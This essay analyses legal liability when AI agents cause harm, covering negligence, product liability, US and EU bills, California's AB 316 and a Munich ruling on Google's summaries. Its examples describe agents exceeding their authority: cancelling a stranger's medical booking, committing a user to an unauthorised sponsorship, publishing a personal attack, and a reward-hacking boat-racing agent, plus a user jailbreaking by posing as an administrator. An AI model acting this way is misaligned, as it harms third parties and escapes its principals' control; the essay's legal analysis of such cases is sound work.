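Congress could define a developer's duty by statute. In September, Rozen (2026) reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* that negotiators were discussing a duty of care in designing AI products, aimed at preventing "catastrophic risks". Such a duty might not help someone with a smaller loss, such as a single medical appointment.

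### What a developer has to foresee

The harm must also have been foreseeable, and whether it was can depend on how broadly the harm is described, as in the gym case. On the narrow view, a reasonable developer must have been able to anticipate the particular route to the harm, here an unchecked cancellation command in a clinic's software. On the broad view, which the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce favours, a reasonable developer need only have been able to anticipate the type of failure, such as an agent altering other people's bookings.

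Herbosch also takes the broad view and argues that negligence law requires only the category of harm to be foreseeable. Some scholars, including Andrew Selbst, have suggested that negligence suits AI poorly because nobody can guard against behaviour they cannot predict. Herbosch replies that a deployer knows an AI system will make errors and can usually tell what an error would do in the task at hand, so relying on the system is like taking any other known risk.

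The broad view of foreseeability can go too far, because foreseeing that AI agents will sometimes cause harm does not help a developer decide what precautions to take. The narrow view has a more serious problem, because a developer that understands its own system poorly can predict fewer routes to harm and so escapes liability more often.

One way to decide how broadly to describe the harm is to look at the precaution the claimant says was missing. An approval step would block wrongful cancellations however they came about, so the developer only had to foresee that agents might attempt them. If the woman instead complains that nobody tested the agent against a particular flaw in the clinic's software, she would need to show that the developer had some reason to expect that flaw.

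Herbosch's argument is also somewhat dated. He wrote in 2025 that AI systems performed specific tasks and therefore caused easily identifiable kinds of harm, but agents now do a much wider range of work. He accepted that the argument might fail for more autonomous agents, whose behaviour could be so unexpected that nobody would foresee even the kind of harm. The attacks disclosed in summer 2026 made unauthorised access foreseeable, but a developer might still argue that an entirely new kind of failure was unforeseeable.

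### Proving that carelessness made the difference

Even if the woman proves that the developer was careless, causation is hard to prove because a carefully built agent might also have cancelled her appointment. Herbosch asks how a victim can show that better programming or training would have prevented a particular error when even well-designed systems make errors. A claim against a deployer has the same problem, because the deployer might otherwise have used a receptionist, who would also make mistakes.

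Error rates can help show whether carelessness caused the woman's cancellation. Suppose the careless version of the agent wrongly cancels 3 appointments in 10,000, and a careful version would have made only one of those three mistakes. There is then a 67 per cent chance that carelessness caused her cancellation, which is enough on the balance of probabilities. If the careful version would have made two of the three mistakes, the chance falls to 33 per cent and she loses, even though carelessness increased the risk by half.

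She would do better to rely on a missing safeguard whose effect is predictable. If the clinic's software should have required a patient's own login to cancel an appointment, the court can be fairly sure that the check would have prevented the cancellation. If the missing safeguard were an approval step, the court would have to decide whether the man would have noticed that the appointment was someone else's and said no.

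Some American courts relax the rule in medical cases through the loss-of-chance doctrine, which compensates a patient for a reduced chance of a good outcome. Herbosch thinks the doctrine should cover doctors who deploy AI, but expects that other victims will mostly be unable to use it. It is unclear whether the doctrine would cover a scheduling company.

### A reasonable alternative design

The woman could also bring a product liability claim. She would first have to show that the agent is a product, because American courts have traditionally reserved the term for tangible things and AI companies often describe their systems as services. Herbosch expects courts to treat AI agents as products anyway. A New Jersey bill, A5607, would settle this question for chatbots. Giella (2026), in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*, reported that it had been with the Assembly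 Appropriations Committee since 19 October. The bill would make providers liable even if they had taken all reasonable care, but its duty concerns injury "to a user", so it might not help a patient who never used the agent.

American law has two main tests for a defective design. Under the consumer expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would reasonably expect. The risk-utility test compares a design's risks with its benefits and with the alternatives. The American Law Institute adopted the risk-utility approach in its Third Restatement of products liability law in 1998. The Restatement is not binding, but many courts follow it. It requires the claimant to prove that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks, and that the product was not reasonably safe without that design.

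The alternative could be different training data, a different technique or an interface that makes human oversight easier. Claimants will probably prefer the interface. To prove that different training would have stopped the cancellation, the woman might have to train and test another model, which few claimants can afford. An approval step is cheap to build and easy for a court to understand. She can therefore argue about the safeguards around the model without asking the court to determine what went wrong inside it.

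Foreseeability is also disputed under this test. In Selbst's example, the victim of an autonomous vehicle crash may have to show that the developer should have anticipated and tested for that particular scenario. Developers cannot test for everything, and at some point the cost of further testing becomes unreasonable.

Liability for defective designs is much less strict than the term "strict liability" suggests, because the risk-utility test depends on what was reasonable. Dean Ball makes this point in a correction at the start of Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, having earlier written that manufacturers were strictly liable for both design and manufacturing defects. Liability for manufacturing defects is strict, so it applies whenever a product departs from its intended design, however careful the manufacturer was.

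Herbosch suggests treating flawed training data as a manufacturing defect, reasoning that data is an ingredient of the model. Claimants would then not have to prove an alternative design, but they would have to trace the harmful output to the flawed data. No established case law supports the classification, and incorrect data is only one of several sources of error.

Inadequate warnings can also make a product defective. Herbosch notes that a developer may avoid liability by warning users properly, but that a general warning cannot make a defective product safe under the EU directive. Warnings go to the people who use or oversee the agent, so the woman whose scan was cancelled would never see them.

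### When someone misuses or changes the system

The developer may argue that somebody else caused the harm. Misuse does not excuse the developer if it was foreseeable, because a reasonable design allows for the mistakes people are likely to make. The developer has a better defence if someone substantially modified the product after it left the developer's control and the modification caused the harm. It can also argue that there was a superseding cause, meaning a later act so unexpected that the earlier wrongdoer is no longer legally responsible. If none of these defences defeats the claim, the court can still divide responsibility between the parties under comparative fault.

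Most US states reduce a claimant's compensation by her own share of the fault, and many refuse it once her share passes about half. The woman did nothing wrong, so this would not affect her. But juries can divide fault among those who caused the harm, as a Florida jury did between a driver and the carmaker in *Benavides v. Tesla*. In many states, each defendant then pays only its own share. If a jury put 60 per cent of the fault on a user with no money and 40 per cent on the developer, she might recover only 40 per cent of her loss. Under the EU directive, she could recover all of it from the developer.

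How these rules apply depends on what the user or deployer did. Suppose first that the man told the agent to get him the earliest appointment "whatever it takes". The developer should expect users to write loosely, so the man's wording would rarely count as a superseding cause. He might also have been careless, but only if a reasonable user would have realised that the agent could cancel other people's appointments. The court would need to see his instruction, his permission settings and any warnings he saw. If the agent had cancelled his own appointment instead, his loose wording could reduce his compensation.

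The man is in a much weaker position if the agent refused to touch other people's bookings and he posed as the clinic's administrator to get around the refusal. This is a jailbreak, an attempt to get a model to break its safety rules. He meant to take someone's place, so he could be liable for an intentional wrong, and the developer would argue that his deception was a superseding cause. That argument is stronger if his technique was new and sophisticated. It is weaker if the technique had circulated online for months, because the safeguard was there to stop that kind of attack and the developer could have foreseen the failure. The court would need to know how hard the safeguard was to defeat, which the developer's own tests might show.

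The scheduling company might instead have fine-tuned the model, training it further on the company's own examples so that it would complete bookings without asking. The company would then be responsible for testing the result. The developer would claim a substantial modification, but if it sells fine-tuning as a service, it can hardly call that unexpected. A better defence would be to show that the original model reliably refused to cancel other people's appointments and the fine-tuned model did not. Comparing the two models' behaviour may be enough, without explaining what changed inside. If the original model also cancelled such appointments fairly often, both companies may share the blame.

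### The AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act*, a bill before the US Senate, would put many of these rules into federal law. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it on 29 September 2025. Its main purpose, according to Hawley's office in *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, is to classify AI systems as products so that people can bring product liability claims against AI companies.

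Under the bill, a developer is liable if the claimant proves careless design, careless instructions or warnings, a broken express promise about the product, or a defective condition that made the product unreasonably dangerous. Liability for an unreasonably dangerous product is strict, and the product must be safe when people use or misuse it "in a reasonably foreseeable manner". The bill also covers financial and reputational injury, which would help businesses that lose money because of an AI agent, since they often cannot recover those losses under existing tort law.

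The definition of "design" includes "unexpected skills or behaviors that appear in the covered product". A developer therefore could not argue that an agent's surprising behaviour was separate from its design. The claimant would still have to show what was wrong with the design, normally by proving that a reasonable alternative design existed. She would not have to prove an alternative if the design was "manifestly unreasonable". A court may also infer a defect without identifying it if the incident was of a kind that defects ordinarily cause and did not result solely from something else.

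The bill ties the alternative-design requirement to the provision on careless design, but describes it with the words "unreasonably dangerous", which come from the provision on strict liability. A court could therefore decide that claimants need an alternative design for both kinds of claim, in which case the strict liability provision would add much less than it appears to.

The bill defines a deployer to include anyone who uses an AI system for personal purposes, so the man with the scheduling agent is both a deployer and a user. A deployer is liable as if it were the developer in two situations: if it substantially modifies the system, or if it intentionally misuses the system contrary to its intended use and the misuse causes the harm. A person who merely words a request badly does neither. State negligence law might still apply, because the bill overrides state law only where the two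 conflict.

A modification is substantial only if it was deliberate, the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated it, and it changed the system's purpose, function, design or use. A scheduling company's changes might not meet this definition if it made them through the developer's own fine-tuning service, even if they removed an important safeguard. A modification excuses the developer from strict liability only if it was the sole cause of the harm. A jailbreak may not count as a modification, since it does not change the system, so the developer could remain liable alongside the man who used it.

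A court must dismiss a deployer from the case, if asked, when the developer is a party, is subject to the court's jurisdiction and can pay, and the deployer is not liable for modification or misuse. This would let the scheduling company get out of the case early if it had sold an unmodified agent. But the developer would have a strong incentive to claim that the company had modified the agent, and the court might have to examine the cause of the harm before dismissing the company.

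If the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer can be liable in its place, to the same extent. A small American company that built its agent on a foreign model could therefore have to pay for the foreign developer's mistakes. It could try to recover the money from the developer, but if the woman could not sue the developer, the company may also find it hard to do so. To reduce this risk, the bill requires foreign developers to appoint a representative in the United States who can receive legal papers.

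Claimants would have four years to sue after they discovered, or should have discovered, both the harm and its cause. If the system is opaque, the cause may take much longer to discover. The bill would also apply to harm that occurred before it became law. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) warns that this may be unfair to defendants. The law firm also doubts that product liability suits systems that keep learning, because a claimant must identify a defect that existed at the time of sale.

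According to PRIA's *AI LEAD Act*, a summary on a bill-tracking site, the Senate had not voted on the bill by late August 2026, though Peter Welch and Angus King had joined Hawley as cosponsors in March. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Supporters could reintroduce it in the new Congress.

### A model bill for the states

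The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risks, has written a model bill for state legislatures, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (Tsalidis). It defines frontier models as those capable of tasks in at least two domains of human thinking, and capable of causing death, serious injury or major disruption if they operated without meaningful human control. The bill has no legal force until a state enacts it.

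The model bill treats a frontier model as a product and its developer as the manufacturer. The developer could not argue in its defence that the model acted autonomously or unexpectedly, a defence California has already restricted through AB 316. Harmful outputs count as the model's product whether or not anyone foresaw them. Foreseeability can still matter, because the claimant must prove a defect under existing state law, where the test for a defect often depends on foreseeable risks.

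Under the model bill, courts deciding whether an AI model was defective would consider factors including its testing, its safeguards against known jailbreaks, and whether a person could realistically have stopped it. An approval button would not by itself protect the developer if nobody had time to read what they were approving. Developers would have to keep test results and logs for at least six years, and a court could draw conclusions against them if relevant records were missing.

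The developer avoids liability for someone else's substantial alteration only if it proves that the alteration occurred and caused the harm. Routine fine-tuning does not count, nor does any change that the developer should have known its release would enable. The developer therefore cannot use this defence if the evidence doesn't show which company's training produced the harmful behaviour.

Deployers and distributors share liability for a defective model if their own conduct was a proximate cause of the harm, meaning one close enough to the harm for the law to hold them responsible. Each could have to pay the claimant in full and then recover part of the money from the others. Like the AI LEAD Act, the model bill defines deployers to include people who use a model for themselves. Read literally, the bill could make the man who worded his request badly jointly liable with the developer, which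 seems odd for a bill that aims to move responsibility towards frontier developers.

| What happened | Ordinary American tort law | AI LEAD Act | Model bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user words a request badly | Developer liable if careless or the design was defective; user liable if careless | Developer may be liable; user is not liable under the bill | Developer liable if the model was defective; user may share liability |
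| A user defeats safeguards on purpose | User liable; developer may be too if the method was foreseeable | User liable as if a developer; developer may remain liable | User may share liability; weak safeguards count towards a defect |
| A deployer fine-tunes the model | Depends on each company's care and on what the fine-tuning changed | Deployer liable only if the change was substantial and unanticipated | Developer normally remains liable; deployer may share liability |

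### The EU's withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022, alongside the new Product Liability Directive. The AI Liability Directive was meant to make negligence claims easier while still requiring proof of fault. It would have applied to claims under national fault-based law, including those against deployers and other professional users whom the Product Liability Directive normally does not cover.

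The proposal's main provision, in Article 4, was a rebuttable presumption that the defendant's fault had caused what the AI system did or failed to do. For the presumption to apply, the claimant had to prove that the defendant was at fault, meaning that they had breached a legal duty intended to prevent that kind of damage, and that the AI system's output had led to the damage. The court also had to find it reasonably likely that the fault had influenced the output.

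Suppose a scheduling company in the EU broke a legal duty to monitor its agent, and the agent cancelled a patient's scan. The patient would have to prove that the company failed to monitor the agent and that the cancellation made her ill. If monitoring would probably have made some difference, the court could presume that the failure to monitor led to the cancellation. The company would then have to show that the agent would have cancelled the scan even with monitoring. This presumption would help with the problem Herbosch identifies, because a patient can often prove a breach and an injury but not what a better-run system would have done.

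For high-risk systems, the presumption would not apply if the defendant showed that the claimant had reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise to prove the link. For other systems, it would apply only if the court considered the link excessively difficult to prove. If the defendant had used the AI for personal purposes, the presumption would apply only if they had interfered with the system's operation, or had failed to control it when they could and should have done so. It would therefore rarely have applied to the man with the scheduling agent.

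The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a wider effort to simplify EU law. The incidents involving AI agents in 2026 have revived the argument over it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, describes a debate in the European Parliament on 22 October that divided the parties supporting Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked for the proposal to be reinstated. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a liability act that would also cover testing and development, where the Product Liability Directive gives little protection.

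Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, opposed new rules and said that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, also considers the Act sufficient for the risks of autonomous agents. That may be right about preventing harm, but the case for compensation remains, because the Act imposes safety duties and lets authorities fine companies without giving an injured person a right to damages.

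The centre-right is not wholly united. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Jahangir that Axel Voss, a German member of Kokalari's political group, is among those who see gaps in the legislation. But the Parliament cannot bring the directive back by itself, because normally only the Commission can propose EU legislation. Virkkunen's position suggests that the Commission will not propose the directive again soon.

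### The case for relying on existing law

The Trump administration also prefers existing law. Eastland (2026) reported in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, consider existing liability laws more effective than new rules. On this view, the threat of lawsuits gives companies a reason to prevent harm, and the government does not have to decide in advance which safeguards they need.

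Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that courts can adapt general principles of tort, contract and criminal law to AI one case at a time, as they have for many earlier technologies. Dickinson also argues that a legislature writing special rules for AI has to guess how the technology will develop. If it guesses wrongly, its rules may lock in early designs and be hard to update. Large companies also have the most influence over such rules, so the law may end up protecting those companies from smaller competitors.

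Others reach a similar conclusion about current law but do not share Dickinson's preference for leaving it alone. Ball argues that tort law applies to AI by default because no statute exempts software from it. This worries him because he expects judges to expand liability unless lawmakers give developers some protection. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, covered in Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), the law professor Paul Ohm praised the common law as flexible enough to handle new situations. Herbosch sees the difficulty of proving causation as an old problem, because courts have long had to decide whether better treatment would have saved a patient.

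The case for relying on existing law is strong where a company was careless in an ordinary way. If a developer ignored warnings that its agent cancelled other people's appointments, a court needs no new principle to hold it liable. But *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Bessent telling Congress that safety depends on making creators "liable for what they build and generate". That goes further than existing law, which generally makes them liable only for what they build carelessly or defectively.

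Courts have also decided few cases of this kind. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security told Eastland that it is unsettled whether AI companies are responsible for securing their models against contributing to harm, or whether users share responsibility for the instructions they give. Courts may eventually settle both questions, but until then claimants bear much of the cost of litigating them. Ball adds that liability does little to prevent catastrophes, because managers tend to ignore risks too large for their company ever to pay for.

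Critics are most concerned about agents that act outside their instructions. Stanciuc reports that Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, warned that an agent might do something that would be criminal if a person did it, and that existing law might hold nobody liable. One reason is that the main US hacking law requires proof of intent. If an agent breaks into a clinic's booking system and neither its developer nor its user intended it to, a prosecutor may find nobody with the necessary intent.

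Negligence does not require intent, so this gap is narrower for compensation than for criminal punishment. The woman with the cancelled scan could still sue a developer that failed to take reasonable precautions against unauthorised access. She would get nothing if the developer, the deployer and the user had all been careful and the product was not defective. A business that suffered only a financial loss might get nothing even from a careless developer.

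Hawley's more recent proposal would probably not close this gap. Before the hearing, he announced a bill to make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Recklessness usually means knowingly ignoring a serious risk, which is harder to prove than carelessness. Ohm, despite his confidence in the common law, urged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable.

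## When the system is said to have made its own choice

The worry that the law might hold nobody liable predates AI agents, and the philosopher Andreas Matthias described it in 2004 in *The Responsibility Gap*. He argued that people can fairly be held responsible for a machine's action only if they knew enough about what it would do and could have made it act differently. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine meets this condition for design flaws, and an operator who ignores the manual meets it for misuse. Perhaps neither meets it if the machine learns, because the manufacturer did not write the rule the machine follows on the day of the accident, and the operator can neither read nor change that rule. In a passage quoted in *Operational Agency*, Matthias wrote that neither can predict, even in principle, how the machine will behave. He concluded that society must either give up such machines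 or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

Matthias was writing about machines that keep learning while in use, but many language models stay fixed between updates. Their developers still cannot predict every action, because training does not settle what a model will do in situations that nobody tested.

The gap is narrower for compensation than for moral blame. A developer that could not have predicted a particular cancellation still decided to release the agent, connected it to tools and chose which actions would need approval. But a defendant may argue in court that the harmful act was the system's and not the defendant's.

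### California's ban on blaming the AI

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants from arguing that an AI system "autonomously caused the harm". It applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI system that allegedly harmed the claimant.

The three verbs cover the whole supply chain, from the company that trained a model to a business that fine-tuned it and a private person who gave it a task. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, the bill applies to any civil action, and its definition of AI covers tools ranging from search engines to the most advanced models.

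Few defendants had argued that an AI system made its own choice. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) found no example of anyone doing so successfully, and its one example of an attempt came from Canada. Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". A British Columbia tribunal rejected this, reasoning that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, whether from a fixed page or a chatbot, and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt $812.02.

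Supporters of AB 316 wanted to settle the point before companies could litigate it for years. The Children's Advocacy Institute, a co-sponsor of the bill, compared AI to a dangerous dog in its letter to the governor, *Request for Signature* (2025), arguing that a negligent owner cannot shift the blame to the dog. The comparison makes the statute sound stronger than it is, because California makes dog owners liable for bites even if they were not negligent, and AB 316 does nothing similar for AI. A claimant must still prove negligence, a defective product or some other recognised wrong.

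The statute still lets defendants raise any other affirmative defence, "including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability", and present evidence of the comparative fault of any other person or entity. In the case of the cancelled medical scan, the developer could still argue that the clinic's software should have checked who was cancelling, that the man told his agent to do "whatever it takes", or that the woman would have become just as ill without the delay.

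### Whether "unforeseeable" brings the defence back

The early version of AB 316 did not list the defences that defendants could still raise. In May 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited a prediction that defendants would say an AI system "acted unforeseeably, a contention this bill seeks to foreclose". TechNet, an industry group, opposed the bill, saying this would remove arguments about foreseeability, careful design and user error, and so amount to strict liability. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce then told a Senate committee that courts might exclude any evidence about how an AI system had behaved.

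The legislature responded by adding the list of surviving defences. In September, the Children's Advocacy Institute reported that the Senate's amendments had ended opposition to the bill and the legislature had approved it unanimously. A court that consults this history will probably conclude that the legislature gave up on excluding foreseeability.

Suppose the woman sues the developer in California. The developer cannot defend itself by asserting that the agent cancelled her appointment autonomously. It may still present evidence about what a careful developer could have known when it released the agent, including that nobody in the industry had seen an agent alter a stranger's booking and that its own tests had shown no sign of this behavior.

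A less clear case is the argument that nobody could have foreseen the cancellation because the agent decides for itself. If the developer offered nothing else, a court would have good reason to reject this argument, since it would apply to every autonomous act and restore the defence that the statute abolished. But the developer might not need a defence, because the claimant in a negligence claim has to show that the harm was foreseeable. The Senate Judiciary Committee stressed that claimants must still prove every element of their case, so the developer can argue that she has not shown foreseeability.

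AB 316 therefore moves the dispute to the familiar question of how broadly to describe the harm, which the statute does not specify. The developer will struggle to argue that the cancellation was unforeseeable if the court describes the harm broadly, but under a narrow description it may win on much the same facts it would have used to blame the agent.

### Google's summaries as Google's own words

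A German court reached a similar result without a special statute. In LG München I (2026), decided on 28 May, the Munich regional court considered Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear above ordinary search results. Two related publishing companies had found that searching for a company name with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested, produced a summary describing them as known for dubious practices. The summary linked them to businesses they had no connection with.

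Google argued that it had merely displayed other people's information. German courts usually treat a search engine as an indirect contributor to unlawful content, which has to act only after someone alerts it to an obvious violation. The Munich court instead treated Google as directly responsible, because the summaries were its own statements. The summaries answered the question in new words, arranged the material under new headings and included claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. The court attributed the results to Google because it had introduced the AI, offered it to users and alone could influence its algorithms.

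Google also argued that users can follow the links and know not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that people who make false statements are not normally excused because others can check them, and that the summaries would be much less useful if everyone had to verify them. It was also concerned that the publishers would otherwise have no remedy. They could not sue the owners of the linked websites, who had never made the false claims, and Google would not have had to act unless the falsehood was obvious.

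No one at Google wrote the false sentences, and nothing in the judgment suggests that anyone there foresaw them. Neither point mattered, because the publishers sought an interim injunction, an order to stop repeating the claims, which German law allows without proof of fault. Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation of the order, but the judgment does not require it to compensate the publishers. Damages would normally require proof that Google acted intentionally or negligently, so what it could foresee would then matter.

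Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, lists decisions from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm that reach similar conclusions under different branches of German law. The Hamburg case concerned false statements by a chatbot. Vetrugno concludes that any company that uses a generative system to communicate with the public is now responsible for the system's output. This conclusion may be premature, because the Hamm court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, and Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reported that Google would challenge the Munich ruling.

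It is also unclear how far the court's reasoning about statements extends to actions. An agent that cancels an appointment does not assert anything in its deployer's name. The court's point about control could still apply, but it fits Google unusually well because Google both built the system and offered it to the public. A scheduling company that sells an agent running on another company's model controls what it offers but has little influence over the model's algorithms.

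### Choice and intention without consciousness

Lawyers and engineers can describe a system as choosing without claiming that it has experiences. In the simplest sense, a system chooses if several actions are open to it and its own processing, not an instruction, determines which one it takes. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gives the example of an AI system that learned to play a boat-racing video game. Its developers rewarded it for scoring points, and it learned that it could score more by driving in circles, hitting other boats and catching fire than by finishing the race. Nobody instructed it to do this, but the behaviour followed directly from the reward.

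A stronger sense of choice involves intention. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) defines intention using a causal model (a map of which events cause which others), the agent's beliefs about that model, and the value the agent places on each outcome. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if it would have had no reason to take that action had the outcome been guaranteed anyway.

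Let *a* be the action that the agent took, *b* some alternative, *X* an outcome of *a*, and *U* the value that the agent expects. The agent intended to affect *X* if, for at least one alternative,

U(b, with X assured) ≥ U(a)

The full definition also groups outcomes that together gave the agent its reason to act, leaving out any that made no difference. The agent must have thought the outcome possible, and the outcome must be the best for the agent among the action's possible results.

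In the fitness-class case, the agent could cancel the booking of the person at the top of the waiting list or leave the list alone. Suppose the agent's behaviour fits a value of 10 for moving its user up and −1 for making that person miss the class. Cancelling is then worth 9 and leaving the list alone 0, so the agent cancels. The following table shows the effect of guaranteeing each outcome in turn. The numbers are invented, but the method would be the same with real ones.

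| What would have happened anyway | Value of cancelling | Value of leaving the list alone | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user moves up | 9 | 10 | Intended as the goal |
| The stranger drops off the list | 9 | 9 | Intended as a means |
| The stranger misses the class but stays on the list | 9 | −1 | A side effect |

If the stranger had dropped off the list on their own, the user would have moved up and the agent would have gained nothing by cancelling, so the removal was its means of reaching the goal. If the stranger had been too ill to attend but still held the place, the agent would have cancelled anyway, so the missed class was not part of its reason for acting. By the same reasoning, the agent in the medical example intended to remove the woman from the list but did not intend her illness.

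The answer changes if the agent cancelled the stranger's place before the user asked to move up, to test whether the booking system would accept the command. If the stranger had already dropped off the list, the agent still would not have known whether the system would accept a cancellation, so it would still have had a reason to send one. The stranger's removal is then a side effect of the test, although the command and the harm are the same.

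A language model's values cannot be read directly, so someone applying the definition has to infer them from behaviour. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues (2024) developed a related definition and used it to infer language models' intentions from their behaviour. In the fitness-class case, this would mean changing the situation so that the user was certain to move up, then checking whether the agent still cancelled.

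Even a firm finding that the agent intended the removal would not make it liable, because it is not a legal person. But the finding would be useful evidence about the developer. An agent that removes people from a list to achieve its goal is likely to do so again whenever that would work, which makes the risk easier to foresee and a safeguard easier to justify. A court might treat a harm that was an accidental side effect differently.

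### Yao's test of where the agent left the task

In *Acting with AI*, a legal framework from Stanford University, Yao (2026) asks where the agent departed from its assigned task and which existing legal rule fits that departure, rather than what the system intended. Yao considers it futile for courts to look for intent inside a neural network, because interpretability research cannot yet support such a finding.

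The idea comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman's work on shared plans. When two people do something together, each person's part of the plan depends on the other's, each adjusts to the other, and both know what they are trying to achieve. AI agents behave enough like partners that people trust them and supervise them less, though Yao does not claim that an AI system can share a plan in this full sense. Harm often follows when the agent does something that was never part of the user's plan.

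Yao divides interactions into three types and matches each with a body of law.

In pure tool use, the person controls every step, as with a calculator or a text editor. If the tool is defective or lacks a proper warning, ordinary product law applies.

In **collaborative planning**, the person and the system each contribute part of the plan. Sometimes the person sets the goal and the agent works out how to reach it, which Yao compares to hiring an independent contractor. In other cases the system gives advice and the person carries it out, as when lawyers in the New York case *Mata v. Avianca* filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Yao applies the law on professional malpractice and negligent misrepresentation to cases of advice. The developer bears more of the responsibility if the system presented guesses as established facts, and the professional bears more if they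 ignored clear warnings from the system.

In **autonomous drift**, the agent replaces the user's goal with another, or starts doing things unconnected to it, without checking with the user. Yao gives the example of a chatbot that gradually moves towards encouraging self-harm, although the vulnerable user never asked for anything like that. The example draws on lawsuits against Character Technologies, which runs a companion chatbot service.

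An incident can contain more than one type. In February 2026, a software maintainer reported that a coding agent had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its contribution. The agent's operator had told it to find bugs, respond to discussions and blog about its work, which was collaborative planning. Yao thinks the agent moved towards drift when it turned the rejection into an attack. A court should therefore classify the particular step that did the harm, by putting four questions to the interaction log:

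1. Does the record contain a goal that a person set?
2. Does a chain of stated subgoals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step, as an ordinary means to an end?
3. Was the step within the agent's declared capabilities and the permissions it had received?
4. Did the agent cross a high-risk boundary without confirmation? A step is high-risk if it is irreversible, affects a third party, has legal consequences or falls outside the user's ordinary environment.

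If the harmful step was unauthorised but connected to the goal, that points to collaborative planning. If no chain connects the step to the goal, or the agent pursued a new aim that it never presented to the user, the step was drift. An agent should ask before crossing a high-risk boundary, but failing to do so does not change the type of interaction. These distinctions assume that the log is complete enough to establish what happened.

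Yao applies a rule about employees to drift. An employer is normally liable for wrongs employees commit within the scope of their job. If a delivery driver makes a short stop for coffee and hits a cyclist, courts may call it a detour and still hold the employer liable. If the driver abandons the round for a day at the beach, courts call it a frolic, and the employer is usually not liable for an accident there. Yao argues that a drifting agent is on a "computational frolic", in which case the user is no longer responsible and the developer is strictly liable for designing a system that could abandon its task without checking.

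The comparison with an employee on a frolic explains why the user should not pay, but not why the developer should. When a human employee goes on a frolic, the employee owes compensation. An AI agent cannot pay, so Yao uses product law to hold the developer liable, and the claimant must still prove that the design was defective. The frolic rule also concerns employees pursuing their own purposes, and a definition of intention like Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's could be used to test whether an AI agent was pursuing an aim that nobody had given it.

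In California, the comparison may also conflict with AB 316. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection asked whether owners of a rogue AI would claim that it had acted outside the scope of its duties. A user who argues that the agent went on a frolic comes close to claiming that it caused the harm autonomously, a defense that AB 316 bars for users as well as developers. The user would be safer arguing that the instruction and permissions given to the agent were reasonable.

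### The Davos sponsorship

In Yao's leading example, an agent committed its user to a large expense without drifting from the task he had given it. In March 2026, the *New York Times* reported that Sebastian Heyneman had asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight, the agent wrote to people involved in the event, bargained with a businessman from Switzerland, and agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman said he could not pay, and the organisers threatened to bar him. He eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

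The sponsorship was plainly outside Heyneman's instructions, but Yao does not treat it as a frolic. Heyneman had set a goal, and buying a sponsorship is an ordinary way to gain access to a conference. The agent pursued an authorised goal by unauthorised means, so the case falls under collaborative planning and the test for independent contractors applies.

That test depends on who controls how the work is done. A client who lets a builder decide how to do the job is generally not liable for the builder's carelessness, but an employer who directs each step of the work is liable. Heyneman chose the goal, while the agent chose the contacts, wrote the messages and negotiated the terms. On Yao's analysis, Heyneman's responsibility depends on whether he controlled or knowingly approved how the agent did this, and a general request for access to Davos should not count as approval for a five-figure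 payment.

Responsibility then moves to the developer, the deployer or the company that supplied the agent's tools, if they let the agent make financial commitments without a spending limit or a confirmation step. Heyneman would share the fault if he had knowingly given the agent blanket authority to pay. Switching on an automatic mode after a specific warning about payments could count against the user, but a general permission to act alone would not excuse a design with no limits on serious commitments.

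This is a sensible division of fault, but Heyneman might still struggle to recover his €4,000. He lost only money, and American product liability law generally excludes purely economic loss. His contract with the company that supplied the agent could matter more than tort law. Whether the agent's promise bound him to the organisers is a separate question of contract law.

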